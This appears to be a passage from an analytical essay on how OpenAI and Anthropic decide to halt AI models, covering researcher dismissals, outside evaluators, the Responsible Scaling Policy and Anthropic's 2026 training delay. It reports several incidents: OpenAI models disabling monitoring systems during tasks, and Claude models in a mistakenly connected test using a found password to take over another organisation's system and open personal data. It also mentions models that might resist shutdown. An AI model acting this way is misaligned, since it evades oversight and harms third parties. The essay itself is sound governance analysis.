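Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests. He later said part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies. The differing accounts could mean that OpenAI investigated a leak and found other breaches, or that it wanted to be rid of three awkward employees and used whatever it found. In April 2024 OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed. His dismissal could be evidence of consistent enforcement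 or of a habit of removing critics. Knowing how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who had broken the same rules would help distinguish between these explanations.

A company that builds powerful models has good reason to keep their designs secret, and caring about safety does not entitle an employee to share them. But safety researchers often need to discuss unreleased models with outside experts, so they need to know exactly what they may share. If OpenAI's account is right, it could reassure the remaining staff by explaining what employees were allowed to share, without revealing the secrets.

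No published account describes the three trying to stop a model, which distinguishes them from David Lochridge at OceanGate. Their dismissal could still make a future halt less likely, because the people who would decide on it rely on what monitoring staff tell them. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. An employee who notices a third case may hesitate to discuss it outside her team, even if the company had sound reasons for all three dismissals.

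### Assessors from outside

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise of independent assessors inside the company, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise in September, which was to match Anthropic's offer of the same access that employees have. Under the agreements, assessors receive whatever access each evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

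Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only employees can supply. Wang worried that staff would now be too afraid to tell assessors "what's really going on".

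Assessors whom OpenAI cannot dismiss as easily as an employee are an improvement, as a classification society would have been for Titan. But their published role is to investigate and report, and OpenAI still decides whether to stop a model.

### What employees have asked for

The dismissed researchers' letter claimed that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July calling for an industry-wide slowdown in the development of advanced AI. In 2023, staff had forced the board to reverse its firing of Altman by threatening to leave. But nearly all of them had joined in then, and the shares they hoped to sell gave them a reason to want him back. The petitioners were a much smaller part of a company that now employs thousands, and a slowdown might reduce the value of their shares. Because they wanted every developer to slow down, OpenAI's leaders could also agree with them and still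 wait for competitors to slow down first.

More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios report *Scoop* of 24 November, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

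All these sources were unnamed, and some were outside the two companies. Two dozen people cannot show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Fears about what executives might do are also weaker evidence than accounts of what they did. However, the sources' anonymity is understandable because the dismissals were less than two months old, and OpenAI's leaders have said similar things under their own names. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before building more capable models.

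OpenAI adopted much of his proposal eight days later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and suggested starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A shared limit would make it easier to stop, because a company that halted would not fall behind one that continued. Until competitors agree to such a limit, OpenAI's engineers still have to persuade their own leaders to halt.

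An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases. Some of the people she spoke to favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies that build them. That would satisfy a rule against releasing dangerous models, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

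## Anthropic: who can stop a model, 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei lost confidence in OpenAI's direction and left in 2020 with six colleagues to found Anthropic, which they promised would be more responsible. Anthropic has since delayed or restricted its Claude models several times for safety reasons. But no published account describes anyone there halting a model against Amodei's wishes. In February 2026, the company dropped a written promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate.

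### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from American laboratory biosafety rules. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could make the work much easier for someone with basic technical knowledge. According to a 2025 Bloomberg profile relayed by Infobae, Anthropic had to add security and block dangerous answers once a model reached ASL-3. If it could not do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

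Under the version in force in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors, but did not need the consent of either. The officer that year was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. He had more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But a co-founder has a large stake in the company's commercial success, whereas NASA's technical authorities are not paid by the programmes they check.

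Other staff could report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer could go to board members. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's exit agreements could have done before 2024. However, the reporting channel was for breaches, so it offered little to an engineer who thought a model that met every rule was still dangerous.

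The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The people the policy restrains therefore draft its amendments, so any real check on them must come from the board.

The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it.

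On paper, the Trust could choose directors who would make Amodei hold back a model or replace him. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees voted with them. Anthropic's founders and staff would then have a formal way to defeat the Trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get Altman back.

The Trust was also slow to take up its role. Time magazine reported that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors in all, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

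### The missing definition of ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The order mattered because a company that writes a rule after building the model already knows what it would lose by obeying it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. This was a sensible way to place the burden of proof, since uncertainty led to more protection. However, the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy did not fully define ASL-4.

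A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did specify which abilities would put a model at ASL-4. The policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations", tests that Anthropic had promised to define before training an ASL-3 model. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not listed it in its main summary of revisions.

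Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if the company could drop it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked, because changes had to go through the board. That is a fair answer to the charge of acting on a whim, but outsiders have no part in the process. In this case, they would have had to read a marked-up document to notice that Anthropic had removed the promise.

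### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish regular risk reports and plans for its safety work.

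Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace, and would lose both influence over the industry and the chance to study the most advanced models. The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". The objection is that competition makes pausing hard, so a promise that lapses when a competitor is close will often lapse when it is needed most. According to Amodei, leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

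Competition weakens the case for halting alone. In the invented example at the start, halting was worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of an accident was above 0.2%. If a competitor's similar product would leave three-quarters of the danger in place, that threshold rises to 0.8%, so a model with a 10% chance of causing the accident would still be worth holding back. As Semafor describes it, the new policy has no such threshold when a competitor is close.

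The change probably also weakened the reporting channel, because an employee who sees the company going ahead without adequate safeguards may no longer have a breach to report.

### Halts from 2025 to 2026

| Halt | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Cost | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Safety staff | Amodei | A short delay during a funding round | Tests of whether the model was as dangerous as staff feared |
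| General release of Mythos, February to June 2026 | Anthropic, without naming anyone | Anthropic | Probably much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Extra safeguards, in the version sold as Fable 5 |
| Some cybersecurity tests and training environments, summer 2026 | Staff who reviewed earlier tests | Anthropic | No figure published | No specific test announced |
| Training of the next model, November 2026 | Anthropic's leaders, without an incident | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | At least six weeks | The company's satisfaction with its progress by January |
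| General release of some new models, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, after finding its misuse filters inadequate | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | "Costly", with no figure | Better filters |

The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best evidence that safety staff can influence a release. Shortly before launch, they warned Amodei that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

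Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae, but the delay was short, and the staff had a test that could settle the question within days. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA had no such test, and their managers had to decide while still uncertain. Bloomberg reported that several of Anthropic's safety researchers had come from OpenAI and would speak out if Anthropic broke its promises. Having already left one company over safety, they could credibly threaten to leave another.

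Anthropic gave up more by delaying Mythos. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He made this estimate while defending the company's record. But Anthropic did keep its most capable model from most paying customers for about four months, a long time in this business.

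The summer halts followed failures. In July Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarised the details that the prospectus later added. A mistake during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner connected the test environment to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and opened somebody's personal data.

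Anthropic notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. As at OpenAI, nobody seems to have noticed at the time, although one session lasted 34 hours, which was plenty of time to intervene.

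### The decision of 30 November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole field had to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The prospectus of 26 October was more guarded. Mowshowitz read it to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

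Five weeks later, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft and to make its behaviour conform better to human intentions. He said he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

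Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. Most of the other AI halts of 2026 came after an escape or a break-in had already done damage, and could only prevent the next one. Halting before training begins also costs less than stopping halfway, when the developer has already spent much of the money.

The company backed the decision by reassigning staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Reassigning staff is stronger evidence of a real halt than a date in an essay, because those people cannot build the next model in the meantime.

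Amodei also disclosed two restrictions on finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Amodei did not say when the filters would be good enough or who would judge them.

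Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

Google also restricted a model that autumn. 9to5Google reported that the company announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited initial access. This limited release resembles Anthropic's early handling of Mythos more than a halt in training.

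### Eleven days after the listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day, but its valuation had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time of Amodei's essay, according to Scripps News.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus described risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported the company's warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that models might "resist shutdown". Anthropic also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, and that safety measures could reduce its revenue and let competitors move ahead. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

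Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Mowshowitz explained that the loss was mainly an accounting effect, because notes that Anthropic had issued to investors rose in value along with its shares. The company had taken in more cash than it spent, and had about $131 billion on hand before it listed.

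Anthropic could therefore afford to wait, unlike OceanGate, which owed its passengers a dive or a refund. Anthropic's largest expense is computing power. It expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity under their contracts was available, probably in December. At that rate, a six-week delay would waste about $4.3 billion if the machines stood idle, but Anthropic can use them to serve customers or test existing models. The greater risk is probably that a competitor releases a better model first.

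The ownership structure makes a halt easier to defend. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Public shareholders also have no real say in how the founders run the company, so they could not force a halt or easily force a restart.

Listing also puts Anthropic under a new pressure, because analysts will now forecast its profit every quarter. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that had narrowly met such forecasts. An AI company could release a model a few weeks early to meet a forecast, much as a factory might postpone maintenance. The decision about restarting training in January will be an early test of this pressure's effect.

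Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence of whether the delay cost the company anything. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, as Tech Trenches acknowledged. Investors may also have already known about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights.

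### Can outsiders check a halt?

Tech Trenches argued that the October and November announcements described the same delay, first as a risk to investors and then as leadership on safety. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but the two descriptions match closely enough to make it likely. If so, the company had decided on the delay before it listed, rather than inventing it afterwards for publicity.

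The article's more serious complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company sets the schedule, announces the delay and judges when its safeguards are ready. Nobody has said who will check the 14-day rule or decide whether a use of a new model counts as safety research. Even so, the critic believed that something had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

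The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could do some of this checking. Amodei promised them the same kind of access as employees. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, probably because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. That supports Amodei's case for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had not given evaluators everything it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

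Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to hide when a model's training started, though it is a reasonable one for hiding how the model works. Anthropic could let an evaluator confirm the start date, the record of the 14-day wait and the tests of the misuse filters without revealing anything a competitor could use.

Some critics suspect commercial motives. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had repeatedly issued warnings in 2026 close to a product launch or a financing event. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed, so the essay did not interrupt that quarter's sales. Large companies can also afford mandatory tests and waiting periods more easily than a new competitor can. Tech Trenches admitted that it could not prove anyone had timed the warnings. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic launches products and raises money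 so often that almost any warning would fall close to one or the other.

Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about the prospectus, citing the rules on what companies may say before going public. Amodei's essays contain the company's main replies. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the Mythos delay supports this. He also wrote that job applicants and customers reward responsible practices, so competitors copy them. The only evidence he offered for this was his experience of recruiting, though OpenAI did promise to match his offer of outside evaluators.

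Amodei also accepted much of the criticism about checking, and wrote that people should not rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves without other safeguards. He said that he still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade him, so an Anthropic engineer who had already reached that conclusion, as some of the employees who spoke to Axios seem to have done, would not know what she had to show.
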